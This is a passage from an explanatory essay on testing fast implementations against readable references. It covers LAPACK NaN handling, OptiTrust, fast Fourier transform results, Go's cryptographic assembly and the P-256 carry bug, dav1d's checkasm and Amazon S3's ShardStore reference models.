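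A few such shortcuts together can hide an invalid input completely. Demmel and colleagues traced the original, non-recursive version of SGESV, LAPACK's single-precision solver for linear equations, on this system:

- 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ = 0
- NaN·x₁ + 2·x₂ = 1

The solver proceeds by elimination:

1. It looks for the largest entry in the first column. Any comparison with NaN is false, so it settles on the 1.
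2. It subtracts NaN times the first equation from the second. The coefficient 2 should become 2 − NaN × 0, which is NaN, but the routine sees the 0 and skips the step.
3. It should change the right-hand side from 1 to 1 − NaN × 0, but another routine skips that multiplication too.
4. It divides 1 by 2 and returns x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5.

The output does not show that the input contained a NaN. A newer, recursive version of the solver uses the matrix-multiplication routine for step 2 and is more likely to return NaN.

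The result 0.5 is correct if the NaN stands for an unknown finite number, because multiplying that number by 0 gives 0. If the number could be infinite, the product has no definite value. Demmel and colleagues follow the floating-point standard, in which 0 × NaN is NaN. They propose that an Inf or NaN should reach the output unless there is a mathematical reason why it shouldn't. They would keep the special treatment of alpha = 0 and beta = 0, remove the other checks for zero, and make the search for the largest entry return the position of the first NaN.

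In the survey behind the proposal, 67% of respondents called exception handling important or very important, but some wanted existing behaviour to change as little as possible because they had a lot of code that relied on it. The checks for zero also save work when the data contain many zeros. Readers can find the shortcuts in the reference code, but they can't tell from it which ones the library should keep.

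Requiring an exact match on invalid values would be too strict. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026) gives the example of adding x, x, 3, −x and −x, where x is so large that x + x overflows. Depending on the order of the additions, the answer can be Inf, −Inf, NaN, 0 or the correct 3. The result also depends on the algorithm. With the triple loop, a NaN in one row of A affects only that row of the result, but Strassen's algorithm, which uses fewer multiplications, can spread it to other rows. The proposed rule therefore accepts either Inf or NaN, and the paper leaves the tests for it to future work.

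### OptiTrust: from the naive program to the fast one, step by step

Tests compare only the outputs of the reference and optimized programs. OptiTrust, a tool by Bertholon and colleagues, records how the first is transformed into the second. The programmer writes a naive program in a C-like language and annotates it with a specification and with facts that hold on each pass through a loop. A checker confirms that the program meets the specification. The programmer then writes a script that transforms the program one step at a time, and the tool can show what each step changed.

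The smallest example is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers element by element and adds up the products in a variable `s`. The script assumes that the length is a multiple of 1,024 and makes the loop parallel in six steps:

1. Split the loop into blocks of 1,024 products.
2. In each block, copy `s` into a temporary variable `t`, add the products to `t`, and copy `t` back into `s`.
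3. Start `t` at 0 instead, and add it to `s` at the end of the block.
4. Turn `t` into an array, so that each block has its own total.
5. Split the loop over blocks in two, so that one loop fills the array and the other adds up its entries.
6. Run the loop that fills the array in parallel.

A programmer can follow each of these steps without seeing the final program. The transformations also rewrite the annotations, and the checker checks the result against the original specification. If a faulty transformation produces code that no longer meets the specification, the check fails, so nobody has to trust the transformations. The checker uses separation logic, a way of reasoning about which parts of memory code may read or change. Separation logic also lets the checker rule out parallel iterations that interfere with one another.

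The guarantee holds for idealized numbers, since OptiTrust treats floating-point numbers as real numbers and machine integers as unlimited whole numbers. Step 3 regroups a sum, which doesn't change the result in real arithmetic but can change it when results are rounded. If `s` holds 10^16 and the next block contributes −10^16, then 1, then zeros, the original loop gives 1 and the transformed one gives 0. The final translation to C is also unverified.

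Bertholon and colleagues tried the method on two larger programs. One is a blur from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. The naive version computes each output pixel from scratch as the sum of w neighbouring input pixels. The fast version handles widths of 3 and 5 separately. For other widths it keeps a running total, adding the pixel that enters the window and subtracting the one that leaves, and it has special code for common numbers of colour channels. A script of about 20 lines turns the naive version's three nested loops into this code, which has six branches. The resulting code stores the totals in 16 bits without checking for overflow. In a window of 258 white pixels, each with the value 255, the true sum is 65,790, but the largest number that fits is 65,535.

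The other program multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, and its script reproduces the optimizations in TVM's code. Another project, described in *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), extends the method to graphics processors.

OptiTrust gives people more to read than the coding agents of Ye and colleagues, which delivered a finished replacement and a proof. Readers can learn both what the fast code computes and why it works. In both larger cases, though, the researchers already knew what fast code they were aiming for. The method also needs a series of steps that people can follow from the original code to the fast code, and an algorithm based on a new mathematical idea may not have one.

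### The Fourier transform: a one-line definition

The discrete Fourier transform is an extreme example of a simple definition with difficult fast versions. It turns n numbers into n others. As IBM Research's *The fast Fourier transform* explains, if the inputs are the heights of a sound wave at regular intervals, each output shows how strongly one frequency is present. The definition is

Xₖ = x₀ + x₁·w^k + x₂·w^(2k) + … + xₙ₋₁·w^((n−1)k), where w = e^(−2πi/n)

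and i is the square root of −1. For n = 4, w is −i, and the definition becomes four sums:

- X₀ = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- X₁ = x₀ − i·x₁ − x₂ + i·x₃
- X₂ = x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃
- X₃ = x₀ + i·x₁ − x₂ − i·x₃

The discrete Fourier transform of (1, 2, 3, 4) is (10, −2 + 2i, −2, −2 − 2i). Each of the n outputs is a sum of n terms, so computing them directly from the definition takes about n² steps.

The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, handles the even and odd positions separately. Here x₀ + x₂ = 4, x₀ − x₂ = −2, x₁ + x₃ = 6 and x₁ − x₃ = −2. Each result is used in two outputs: X₀ = 4 + 6, X₂ = 4 − 6, X₁ = −2 − i·(−2) and X₃ = −2 + i·(−2). That takes eight additions and subtractions instead of twelve. Repeating the split for longer inputs reduces the work to about n log n steps, which for a million inputs is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. A student can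 learn in an afternoon why the method agrees with the definition.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm for the Fourier transform that takes on the order of n·(log n)^(1−ε) steps. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, gives ε as 10^−13 and sees no practical value in the result for now. For a million inputs, the saving over n·log n is about three parts in ten trillion, ignoring constant factors.

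In November, OpenAI proved a much stronger result. The least number of operations grows as n·√(log n), up to a factor smaller than any fixed power of log n. Maier (2026) outlines the method in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. It begins with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform whose coefficients are all plus or minus one, and processes many inputs together. At almost every position, a polynomial of surprisingly low degree gives the exact result. The remaining positions are known in advance, and the algorithm corrects them separately. The proof then extends the method to the Fourier transform.

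### What a reader of the definition understands

A person who knows the one-line definition and trusts the proof knows what the November algorithm returns for every input in exact arithmetic, which is enough to use its output in a larger calculation. But the definition doesn't mention the polynomial or the repairs, so the same person couldn't explain why the algorithm works or adapt it to a related problem.

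Like the bit-counting loop, the definition leaves out how many operations the fast version needs. For that, a reader needs the statement that comes with OpenAI's proof, written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Maier describes it as short and readable. It defines an operation as a weighted sum of two earlier values, and the transform's complexity as the smallest number of operations that produces it. The statement is worth reading because a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean can leave the machine checking something other than what people intended, as Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. In an outside rebuild of the proof, the checker accepted the original statement and rejected one with a deliberately altered exponent.

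That operation count leaves out much of what determines the speed of real code, including memory access and the size of constant factors. Maier notes that even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of about four or five for a million samples, before constants. The effect of rounding is also unknown, and neither the definition nor the operation count would reveal it. If the algorithm produced intermediate values near 10^16 for an answer near 1, double precision could lose the answer entirely, as it did in the sum above.

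Even specialists have found it hard to understand how such algorithms work. The day after OpenAI's October release of 372 results, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. The release included a method for multiplying large integers that is faster than the previous best, which David Harvey had helped to discover. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey reported that after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction of the new paper, even though he knew exactly what the algorithm computes.

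Harvey gave up reading the paper and learned most of this by questioning an AI model about it. By December, Vitalik (2026) had published an illustrated account of the multiplication algorithm in *What AI math is like*. It shows, for example, how to arrange a Fourier transform of length 15 as a grid of five rows and three columns, and how the algorithm then combines steps along the two directions. Explanations like these can help people understand the algorithm in ways a definition can't. But nobody can run an explanation and compare its output with the algorithm's, so readers have to check it by following the argument.

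## Hand-written assembly: Go's cryptography library and the dav1d video decoder

Most programmers let a compiler choose the machine instructions, but people who write cryptography and video software often choose some of them by hand, using assembly language. A line of assembly normally stands for one instruction on one type of processor, so a project that supports both Intel and Arm chips needs a separate routine for each. The cryptography library of Google's programming language Go and dav1d, the VideoLAN project's decoder for AV1 video, both contain such routines. Both projects compare their assembly with more readable versions of the same functions, written in Go and C respectively. Unlike the matrix routines of the BLAS, this code works with whole numbers, so two correct versions can produce identical output, bit for bit.

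### Seven instructions for one term

The signature scheme Ed25519 repeatedly squares 255-bit numbers. A register holds only 64 bits, so Go's code splits each number into five 51-bit pieces, l0 to l4. The square includes the term 38·l1·l4. On Intel and AMD processors, the assembly adds it to a running total like this:

```
MOVQ 8(CX), DX         // fetch l1
LEAQ (DX)(DX*8), AX    // l1 + 8·l1 = 9·l1
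LEAQ (DX)(AX*2), AX    // l1 + 2·(9·l1) = 19·l1
SHLQ $1, AX            // double that: 38·l1
MULQ 32(CX)            // multiply by l4; the product fills two registers
ADDQ AX, SI            // add its lower half to the total
ADCQ DX, BX            // add its upper half, plus any carry
```

The last instruction, `ADCQ`, is an add-with-carry. If the sum of the lower halves doesn't fit in 64 bits, the processor records a carry of 1, and `ADCQ` adds it to the next sum, as in column addition on paper.

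The full assembly routine has 167 lines, counting comments and blank lines, while the Go version has about 70. The Go version is easier to read, but a simpler statement of the function would be "square the number and take the remainder after division by 2^255 − 19". To understand the 38 in the Go code, a reader has to know that l1·l4 stands for a multiple of 2^255, that 2^255 leaves a remainder of 19, and that the product occurs twice. Go also runs this version on processors for which it has no assembly, so it had to be written for speed as well as clarity.

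### Go's rule for new assembly

Go Wiki's *AssemblyPolicy* sets the conditions for adding assembly to the cryptography library:

- Every assembly function needs a reference implementation in Go, and the tests must run the two side by side.
- The assembly should come in units of 25 to 75 lines, with the higher-level logic in Go. If calling such small units from Go is too slow, wrappers must still let Go tests call each one.
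- The assembly and the reference must have the same interface on every architecture, unless the processors have fundamentally different capabilities.
- The Go code must say why the function needs assembly, for example because of a specific gain in speed.
- Someone must commit to maintaining the code, either Go's security team or the outside contributor. If the code needs changes and its maintainer is unavailable, Go removes it.

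Under the policy, a small amount of assembly that gives a 50% speedup is better than twice as much assembly that gives 55%. It applies to new code, and some older routines do not comply. The squaring routine, for instance, is more than twice the recommended length.

Its tests generate random numbers, square each one with both versions, and check that the results are identical and that their pieces stay within the permitted sizes. Another test squares a number up to 120 times in a row with each version and compares the results.

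Because Go's developers must give a reason for using assembly, they can reconsider it as the compiler improves. In May 2026, after a compiler improvement had made the compiled Go code faster than the assembly, Bleecher Snyder (2026) proposed deleting the assembly squaring routine from *crypto/internal/fips140/edwards25519/field*. One squaring took 8.4 nanoseconds in compiled Go and 8.8 in assembly. The change added 3 lines and removed 328, including the tests that compared the two versions, which were no longer needed because only the reference would remain. Filippo Valsorda, one of the library's maintainers, approved it.

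### A subtraction that fails once in 2^32 times

P-256 is an elliptic curve that many digital certificates rely on. Its arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p slightly smaller than 2^256. To subtract b from a, the code needs a − b if a ≥ b, and a − b + p otherwise. Computing only the value it needs could take a different amount of time in each case and so reveal something about a secret key. Cryptographic code therefore usually runs in constant time, executing the same instructions whatever the inputs. Go's assembly routine `p256SubInternal` computes both values and discards one.

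Devlin and Valsorda, in *The PARIS256 Attack*, explain how an early version of this routine went wrong. The logic is easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose that registers hold two decimal digits, so results wrap around at 100, and that the prime is 97. The routine does the following:

1. Subtract b from a to get the first candidate. Set a marker to −1 if the result wrapped around, and to 0 if it did not.
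2. Add 97 to get the second candidate. If the sum reaches 100, keep the last two digits and record a carry of 1.
3. Add the carry to the marker.
4. If the marker is now 0, keep the second candidate. Otherwise, keep the first.

| Subtraction | First candidate | Second candidate | Marker | Result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 − 20 | 30 | 27, carry 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 − 50 | 70, wrapped | 67, carry 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 67 | 67 |
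| 50 − 48 | 2 | 99, no carry | 0 + 0 = 0 | 99 | 2 |

The mistake is in step 3, which checks whether the marker is 0 using an add-with-carry that also adds the unrelated carry from step 2. Step 4 then makes the opposite choice from the one the original marker calls for. These two errors cancel whenever step 2 produces a carry. Because 97 is close to 100, step 2 almost always produces one, and the routine fails only when the difference is 0, 1 or 2.

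The real routine wraps around at 2^256, and p is about 2^224 smaller than that. It fails when a − b is between 0 and about 2^224, meaning the top 32 bits of the difference are all 0. For random inputs, this happens about once in 2^32 subtractions. The routine then returns a number that is too large by p. This is often harmless because the number still has the right remainder modulo p, but a later step that requires a number below p can go wrong.

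`p256SubInternal` returns p instead of 0 when it subtracts any number from itself, so a single hand-picked test that called it directly could have caught the fault. But it was an internal step of larger assembly routines that add and double points on the curve. A test of those routines would have needed a point that produced two nearly equal numbers partway through the calculation. This is a good argument for the small, separately testable units in Go's policy.

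Random tests had missed the bug, as is likely with such a rare error. Valsorda writes in *Go Assembly Mutation Testing* that it was discovered in 2017, when a colleague at the internet company Cloudflare found a certificate that failed to validate in Go. Vlad Krasnov of Cloudflare wrote a patch, which Langley submitted that April (*crypto/elliptic*, 2017). The patch replaced five lines of assembly and added 36 lines of tests. The new code checks the marker without adding the carry and reverses the choice in step 4.

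### From a rare error to a stolen key

Adam Langley, who submitted the fix for the bug, thought an attack was unlikely but said it "would be a cool paper". Devlin and Valsorda then worked out an attack.

Some encryption software reuses the same secret key, multiplying it each time by a curve point supplied by the other party. Devlin and Valsorda searched for points that would trigger the bug only if the next few bits of the key had particular values. If the software failed on such a point, they learned those bits and could search for points to test the next ones. They recovered a full key from a test server this way. The attack took a little over 800 attempts on average and less than 5,000 hours of processor time, which they could rent for under $50.

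Brumley and colleagues published a very similar attack in 2011, as Devlin and Valsorda acknowledge, on a bug in the OpenSSL cryptography library that people had also thought unexploitable. CCC's *Squeezing a key through a carry bit*, the abstract of a talk about the Go attack, says that carry bugs are fairly common and that people usually consider them too small to matter. A one-in-2^32 error is negligible for random inputs, but an attacker can search for the inputs that cause it. Agreement with a reference on millions of random inputs is therefore much weaker evidence for cryptography than for software whose inputs nobody chooses maliciously.

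A formal proof can close this gap. In May 2021, Go imported arithmetic code that the Fiat Cryptography project generates from a verified model. The proof covers carries, which are among the hardest parts to test. Go's developers wrote that it "would probably have prevented" the P-256 bug.

### Why coverage reports miss the gap

Constant-time code, like the fast bit counter, handles rare cases without an `if`. A single test of `p256SubInternal` executes every instruction, so coverage is complete even if every test in the suite discards the same candidate result.

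In 2019, Valsorda tried to record the processor's flags while the tests ran. A flag is a single bit that one instruction leaves for later ones, such as the carry. The recording almost worked, but not well enough to use. Valsorda later turned to mutation testing, which works like this for Go's assembly:

1. The assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, lists all the instructions in the routine.
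2. A test program picks an instruction that depends on a flag and replaces it with one that behaves as if the flag were always 0.
3. It runs the library's quick tests, then the full set if the quick ones pass.
4. If any test fails, the suite has noticed the change. If they all pass, no test depends on the instruction handling a flag of 1 correctly, and the program reports a gap.
5. It repeats the process with the flag treated as always 1.

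Addition on paper shows why both changes are necessary. In 47 + 38, the right-hand column gives 15, so the left-hand column becomes 4 + 3 + 1 and the answer is 85. If the instruction ignores the carry, the answer becomes 75 and a test of this sum fails. A test of 41 + 32 still passes because that sum has no carry, but it catches the opposite change, which always adds a carry and gives 83 instead of 73. A suite containing only sums like 41 + 32 would have full coverage but would never test a sum that needs a carry.

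On Arm processors, the instruction `ADCS` adds two registers and the carry, then sets the flags for later instructions. To ignore the carry, Valsorda replaces `ADCS` with `ADDS`, which does the same addition without the carry. To force a carry, Valsorda inserts an instruction just before `ADCS` that sets the carry to 1. The related instruction `ADC` doesn't change the flags, and later instructions may still need them, so the mutation that forces a carry replaces `ADC` with a plain addition and then adds 1, which also leaves the flags unchanged. If a mutation disturbed anything else, a test might fail for that reason and hide a gap in the tests. For select instructions, which keep one of two candidates, one mutation always keeps the first and the other always keeps the second.

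### The gaps in P-256

Valsorda first ran the tool on the Arm version of the P-256 code. It found untested instructions in several places, including `p256SubInternal`, the Arm counterpart of the routine that had failed on Intel and AMD processors in 2017. Valsorda's log, published under the username FiloSottile (2025), lists at least 33 instructions that the tool could change in at least one way without making any test fail.

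The original instructions may all be correct, and some of the 33 undetected changes may not even indicate a missing test. For several select instructions, the tests passed whichever candidate the modified code kept. The two candidates may always have been equal in the tests, or nothing later in the calculation may have used the result. If nothing used the result, no test could detect the change. A person has to read the assembly to find out which explanation is right.

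Some of the gaps are also very hard to fill. One instruction on the list adds only the carry to a 64-bit word. It produces a new carry only if all 64 bits are already 1, which happens with probability 2^−64 for a random word. A tester who can't set the word directly has to find an input that produces it many steps later. Valsorda describes writing such tests as tedious and sometimes really hard, and concludes that the P-256 code needs splitting into smaller operations.

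Adding a test for a known failure doesn't always catch the next one. After a later P-256 bug, the developers added a test that multiplied the curve's starting point by numbers within 32 of the curve's order. Multiplying by the order gives the curve's equivalent of zero. Go's *crypto/elliptic* records a new report that multiplying by the order minus 34 also wrongly gave zero. A developer reproduced the error by extending the test beyond 32.

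*The 2025 Go Cryptography State of the Union* (Valsorda, 2025), a talk given in August 2025, described using mutation testing on every proposed change, so that a contributor whose tests ignored a carry would have to add one that covers it. Valsorda had planned the tool for Go 1.26, which was released in February 2026, but by mid-April the commit history of Go's assembler options showed no sign of the option that the tool needs. The prototype had demonstrated gaps in the tests but had not yet become a routine check in Go's shared assembler.

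The security firm Trail of Bits also audited the library's basic cryptographic code, including the assembly, and found no vulnerabilities in Go's own code. For functions whose behaviour depends on the length of their inputs, the developers test every combination of lengths. Two inputs of 0 to 200 bytes have 40,401 combinations, too many to store all the expected answers, so the developers combine the outputs of each implementation into one short hash and compare the two hashes. A mismatch shows that there is a bug but not where it is.

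### checkasm: comparing video code with C

A video decoder applies the same simple operations to millions of pixels, so vector instructions can make it much faster. The assembly has to match the C version bit for bit because the AV1 standard defines the decoded picture exactly. A decoder also predicts later pictures from earlier ones, so a small error can spread through a video.

dav1d's developers compare them with checkasm, a tool that originated in other video projects. VideoLAN has since turned dav1d's copy into a separate tool. VideoLAN's *checkasm* shows a test for a function that adds two rows of 8-bit numbers:

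1. Fill two input rows with quasi-random values.
2. Clear two output rows, one for each version.
3. Run the C function and the assembly on the first number in each row, and compare every output.
4. Clear the outputs again and repeat with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 numbers.
5. Measure the speed of the assembly on the longest row.

If the results differ, checkasm prints them side by side. It also prints the seed of its random-number generator, so a developer can repeat the test. In one sample failure, the two outputs match for the first 60 bytes, but the assembly's last four bytes are all AA in hexadecimal. FFmpeg's *writing tests*, a guide to the tool, explains that checkasm clears output buffers to this value. The four bytes therefore show that the assembly stopped writing before the end of the row.

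The choice of lengths matters as much as the random values. Suppose the assembly processes 16 numbers at a time and then handles any left over. A row of 8 runs only the code for leftovers, and a row of 32 runs only the code for full groups. No power of two runs both in the same call, so the tests could miss an error in the transition between them. This may matter little in AV1, whose standard block dimensions are powers of two, but a general-purpose library would need a test with a length such as 17.

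checkasm also looks for faults that a comparison of outputs would miss. A function may use some registers freely but must restore others before it returns, because the calling code may still need them. A C compiler takes care of this automatically, so the C reference contains nothing about it. An assembly routine can write every pixel correctly and still damage a register, causing a crash somewhere else. checkasm checks the registers after each call and names any that the routine failed to restore. On Intel, AMD, Arm and RISC-V processors it also checks the stack, the area of memory where functions keep temporary data. On PowerPC it has none of these checks, so passing the same test there is weaker evidence.

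Gramner, one of the tool's original authors, describes another such mistake in a commit message. When a program passes a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register, the upper half may contain anything. It usually contains zeros, so assembly that wrongly reads all 64 bits can work for a long time before it fails. checkasm is designed to expose this mistake. The C function avoids it because its author declares the number's type and the compiler generates code that uses only the lower half.

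The C version is also the baseline for speed. In VideoLAN's sample run, the best routine for decoding symbols was 3.45 times as fast as C, taking 12.8 processor cycles instead of 44.1. Another routine took 7.4 cycles, compared with 7.1 for C. That difference is smaller than the measurement error on a busy computer, but it gives a developer reason to question whether to keep the routine.

### Why random inputs suit pixels better

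Two 8-bit pixels have only 65,536 possible combinations, and the sum of a random pair exceeds 255, the largest 8-bit value, about half the time. Random tests therefore quickly expose a routine that mishandles this overflow. Even if an error affected only the pair (255, 255), testing about 190 rows of 1,024 random pairs would reveal it with 95% probability. Reaching the same probability for the P-256 error would take about 13 billion random subtractions.

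The size of the numbers explains only part of this difference. Carries are common in big-number arithmetic too, since adding two random 64-bit words produces one about half the time. The P-256 fault was rare because it required 32 particular bits in the result of a subtraction to be 0 at once. Pixel routines usually apply the same short calculation to each position, so one call tests that calculation separately at hundreds of positions. A P-256 multiplication is a long chain of steps, and a tester can't easily control the numbers that reach a subtraction in the middle.

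Tests with random pixels can still miss errors in routines that combine many values. OptiTrust's blur, for example, overflows its 16-bit total on a window of 258 white pixels. Random pixels average 127.5, so 258 of them add up to only about half the limit. A random test would practically never trigger the overflow, while a plain white image would trigger it immediately. checkasm therefore lets developers fill a buffer with what FFmpeg's guide calls "pathological test bytes" instead of uniformly random ones, and restrict values to the range a given video format allows.

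## A storage system: the reference models inside Amazon S3

Unlike the assembly routines in Go and dav1d, which keep nothing after they return an answer, a storage system has to give back data it received months ago, even if the power has failed since. Amazon S3 stores customers' files over the internet and held more than 500 trillion in March 2026, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what’s next* (2026).

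ShardStore is a program that manages the disks in S3's storage machines. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon's engineers check ShardStore against small reference implementations, which they call reference models. At the time, ShardStore held hundreds of petabytes of customer data, and its code changed constantly.

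### Why ShardStore is hard to review

ShardStore has a simple interface for the rest of S3: `put` stores a value under a key, `get` returns the value, and `delete` removes it. The implementation is complex because it has to manage that data on disk.

ShardStore divides each disk into tens of thousands of regions called extents. It can only append data to an extent, so it can't immediately reuse the space of a deleted value. Garbage collection frees that space later. It picks an extent, copies the data still in use to other extents, updates the index and resets the original extent so that ShardStore can write over it.

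The index, a log-structured merge tree, records where each value is. It collects recent entries in memory, writes them to disk in batches and occasionally merges the batches. The batches are also stored in extents, so garbage collection has to move parts of the index too.

Each `put` needs at least three writes to disk: the value, its index entry, and a record of where the newest part of the index is. If the power fails after the index entry has reached the disk but before the value has, the index points to data that isn't there. ShardStore therefore tracks which writes must reach the disk before which others, and within those limits it combines and reorders writes for speed. A reviewer would have to consider every allowed order, with a crash at every point. The reviewer would also have to consider how garbage collection, index maintenance and customers' requests interfere with one another,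 because they run at the same time.

### A hash table with the same interface

The reference model for the index is a hash table, a common structure that keeps keys and values in memory. It offers the same operations as the tree, so a test can call both in the same way. In outline, it needs little more than this Rust code:

```rust
struct ReferenceIndex {
    map: HashMap<u32, u32>,
}

impl ReferenceIndex {
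    fn put(&mut self, key: u32, value: u32) { self.map.insert(key, value); }
    fn get(&self, key: u32) -> Option<u32>  { self.map.get(&key).copied() }
    fn delete(&mut self, key: u32)          { self.map.remove(&key); }
    fn reclaim(&mut self)                   { }  // garbage collection
}
```

Garbage collection does nothing in the model because it should never change what a caller can see. In slides about the work, Bornholt and colleagues trace a `put`, a garbage collection and a `delete`. With made-up extent numbers, the sequence looks like this:

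| Operation | Hash table afterwards | What happens on ShardStore's disk |
|---|---|---|
| `put(a, 5)` | a = 5 | ShardStore writes 5 to extent 18 and adds an index entry for a |
| Garbage collection of extent 18 | a = 5 | ShardStore copies 5 to extent 19, updates the index and resets extent 18 |
| `delete(a)` | empty | ShardStore removes a from the index; the 5 stays in extent 19 until a later collection |

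After each operation, the test compares the two results and checks that both versions hold the same keys and values. If garbage collection did not copy the 5, the test would fail on the second row, immediately after the operation that lost the data. The 5 left behind in the last row is not an error, because no caller can reach it.

Property-based tests generate random sequences of such operations, and the team routinely runs tens of millions of sequences before each deployment. The tests run ShardStore on a disk simulated in memory. A real hard disk can do only about 120 random reads or writes a second, according to All Things Distributed's *Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3* (2023).

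Purely random inputs would test very little, because if keys were random 64-bit numbers, a `get` would almost never ask for a key that an earlier `put` had stored. The generator therefore prefers keys it has already used, and it favours data sizes close to the disk's page size, where bugs are common. Bornholt and colleagues also tried copying the mix of requests and object sizes in real customer traffic, but this made no difference. They now add such a bias only if they can measure its benefit, because each one builds the tester's assumptions into the tests.

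### Which writes a crash may lose

The hash table never loses a value, but a crash can destroy recent writes that ShardStore still held in memory. This loss is allowed, so an exact comparison would report errors in correct code.

ShardStore returns a receipt for each operation that changes data, which a caller can use to check whether the change has safely reached the disk. After a simulated crash, the test checks the receipt for each write. If the write was safely on disk before the crash, ShardStore must return the same value as the hash table, unless a later write replaced it. If the write was not yet safely on disk, it may be missing. Suppose a test stores a = 5, forces it to disk, stores b = 7 and then simulates a crash. ShardStore must still return 5 for a, but it may have lost b.

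ShardStore supplies the receipts, so its own output partly determines what the test accepts as correct, much as a processor core's does in DiffTest. If every receipt always showed "not yet", the test would accept any loss of data. A second rule therefore requires every receipt to show that its write is safe after a normal shutdown. The tests don't check how quickly receipts confirm writes, so a receipt can still take longer than necessary.

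The simulated crashes are fairly coarse. For each component, the test either saves everything the component holds in memory or loses it all, though random sequences can also save a component's data partway through. The team tried a much slower version that covered every combination of saved and lost disk blocks. It found no further bugs, so they don't run it by default.

### What a disk error may change

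Disks also fail while ShardStore keeps running. If an operation makes three writes and the second one fails, the other two may still take effect. The hash table doesn't represent individual disk writes, so it can't predict the result. Including them would have made the model hard to maintain.

The test instead sets a flag when it injects a disk error and compares less strictly from then on. A `get` that runs into the error may return nothing, but it must never return the wrong data. This looser rule could hide unrelated bugs, so the team also runs the tests without disk errors.

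### Operations that run at the same time

Overlapping operations must be linearizable, which means their results must match those of running them one at a time in some order, with each operation taking effect between its actual start and end. Suppose two clients write to the same key at the same time, one storing 5 and the other 6. Once both have finished, a `get` may return either number. But if nobody writes to the key again, two `get`s in a row can't return 5 and then 6. The hash table can still give the right answer for each possible order.

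The threads in a large test can interleave in far too many ways to try them all. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and even a fairly small test of all of ShardStore has tens of thousands of steps. The team uses the Loom tool to try every interleaving of small, critical pieces of code. For larger tests, the team wrote and published Shuttle, which picks interleavings at random.

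Engineers write these tests by hand, and a test may check only one consequence of linearizability. In one test, a thread stores new values and reads them straight back while garbage collection and index maintenance run beside it. With this test, Loom found a bug in the interaction between those two tasks, each of which worked correctly on its own. Index maintenance wrote a new piece of the index to an extent, but before it recorded the piece's location, garbage collection ran on the extent, found no record of the piece and discarded it. Index maintenance then recorded the location of data that no longer existed. In the corrected code, index maintenance locks the extent until it has recorded the location.

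The team doesn't test crashes during overlapping operations, because it has found no effective way to automate this.

### Sixteen issues, two of them in the models

Bornholt and colleagues list 16 issues that these checks kept out of production. Five were errors in ordinary operation, five involved crashes and six involved concurrency. Most could have lost data or stored it incorrectly.

Issue 10 came from a planned change to garbage collection. ShardStore stores data in chunks. Each chunk starts with a fixed two-byte marker and has a random identifier at both ends, so that ShardStore can tell whether the chunk is complete. The bug needed an unlucky series of events:

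1. ShardStore writes chunk A, and the last two bytes of its closing identifier fall on the next page of the disk.
2. A crash destroys the second page but not the first. This is allowed, because ShardStore had not yet reported chunk A as safe.
3. After restarting, ShardStore writes chunk B at the beginning of the second page and reports it as safe. The page now starts with chunk B's marker.
4. By chance, the marker matches the two lost bytes of chunk A's identifier. Garbage collection therefore takes A for a complete chunk and skips past the start of B, so it never notices B.
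5. Garbage collection resets the extent, and chunk B is lost.

With a random identifier, the two bytes match once in 65,536 times. The crash and the chunk's size also have to be right, although favouring sizes near a page boundary makes a suitable chunk more likely. The random tests found the bug on the developer's machine, before anyone else had reviewed the code. The reference model is a hash table, with no pages, markers or identifiers. It only requires that chunk B's data still be there, and this was enough to expose a mistake that a reader could not have predicted from the model alone.

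Two of the 16 issues were faults in the reference models. In issue 9, a model was not updated correctly after a crash during garbage collection. The first random sequence to reveal this had 61 operations, including 9 crashes and 14 writes totalling 226 KiB. The testing tool automatically reduced it to six operations, including one crash and two writes totalling two bytes. In issue 15, a model could give two chunks the same locator. Other code used locators to find chunks and relied on each locator being unique.

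Two in 16 is a smaller share than in XFUZZ's tests of the NutShell processor, where 18 of 51 bugs were in the reference. But even a model about one-hundredth the size of the real program can be wrong, so when the two disagree, engineers have to consider that the bug could be in either.

### The cost of the models and the checks

All of ShardStore's code is in Rust, including the models and tests:

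| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| ShardStore itself | 44,048 |
| Ordinary unit and integration tests | 19,540 |
| Reference models | 450 |
| Checks of ordinary operation | 4,860 |
| Checks of crashes | 2,661 |
| Checks of concurrency | 901 |

The models are short enough to read in one sitting, but the checking code is 8,422 lines, almost 19 times as long. Some of that code matters to a reader who wants to know what ShardStore promises. Anyone who read only the hash table would conclude that a value is permanent as soon as `put` returns, because the rule that a crash may destroy recent writes is in the crash checks.

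AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* says the models and checks add about 13% more code "on top of the implementation". The line counts give 20%, and 13% is closer to their share of all the code, including ordinary tests. Either figure is small compared with a full proof. VeriBetrKV, a research project that proved a key-value store correct, needed seven lines of proof for each line of code. At that rate, ShardStore would need more than 300,000 lines of proof.

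Two specialists in formal methods worked full-time on the models and checks for nine months, and a third joined them for three months, which makes 21 months of work. Judging by the line counts, most of that time probably went into the checks.

### How the models stayed up to date

The specialists first wrote models in modeling languages such as Alloy. They switched to Rust after they and ShardStore's engineers discussed who would maintain the models. The engineers already knew Rust, so they could change a model and the product together, and colleagues could review both changes at once.

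The team later also used the models as stand-ins in unit tests. Code that handles requests needs an index, but its tests can use the hash table instead of a real tree on a disk. If an engineer adds an operation to the index and wants to test code that calls it, the hash table often needs that operation too. Engineers therefore update the model to get their own tests working, even if they aren't thinking about specifications.

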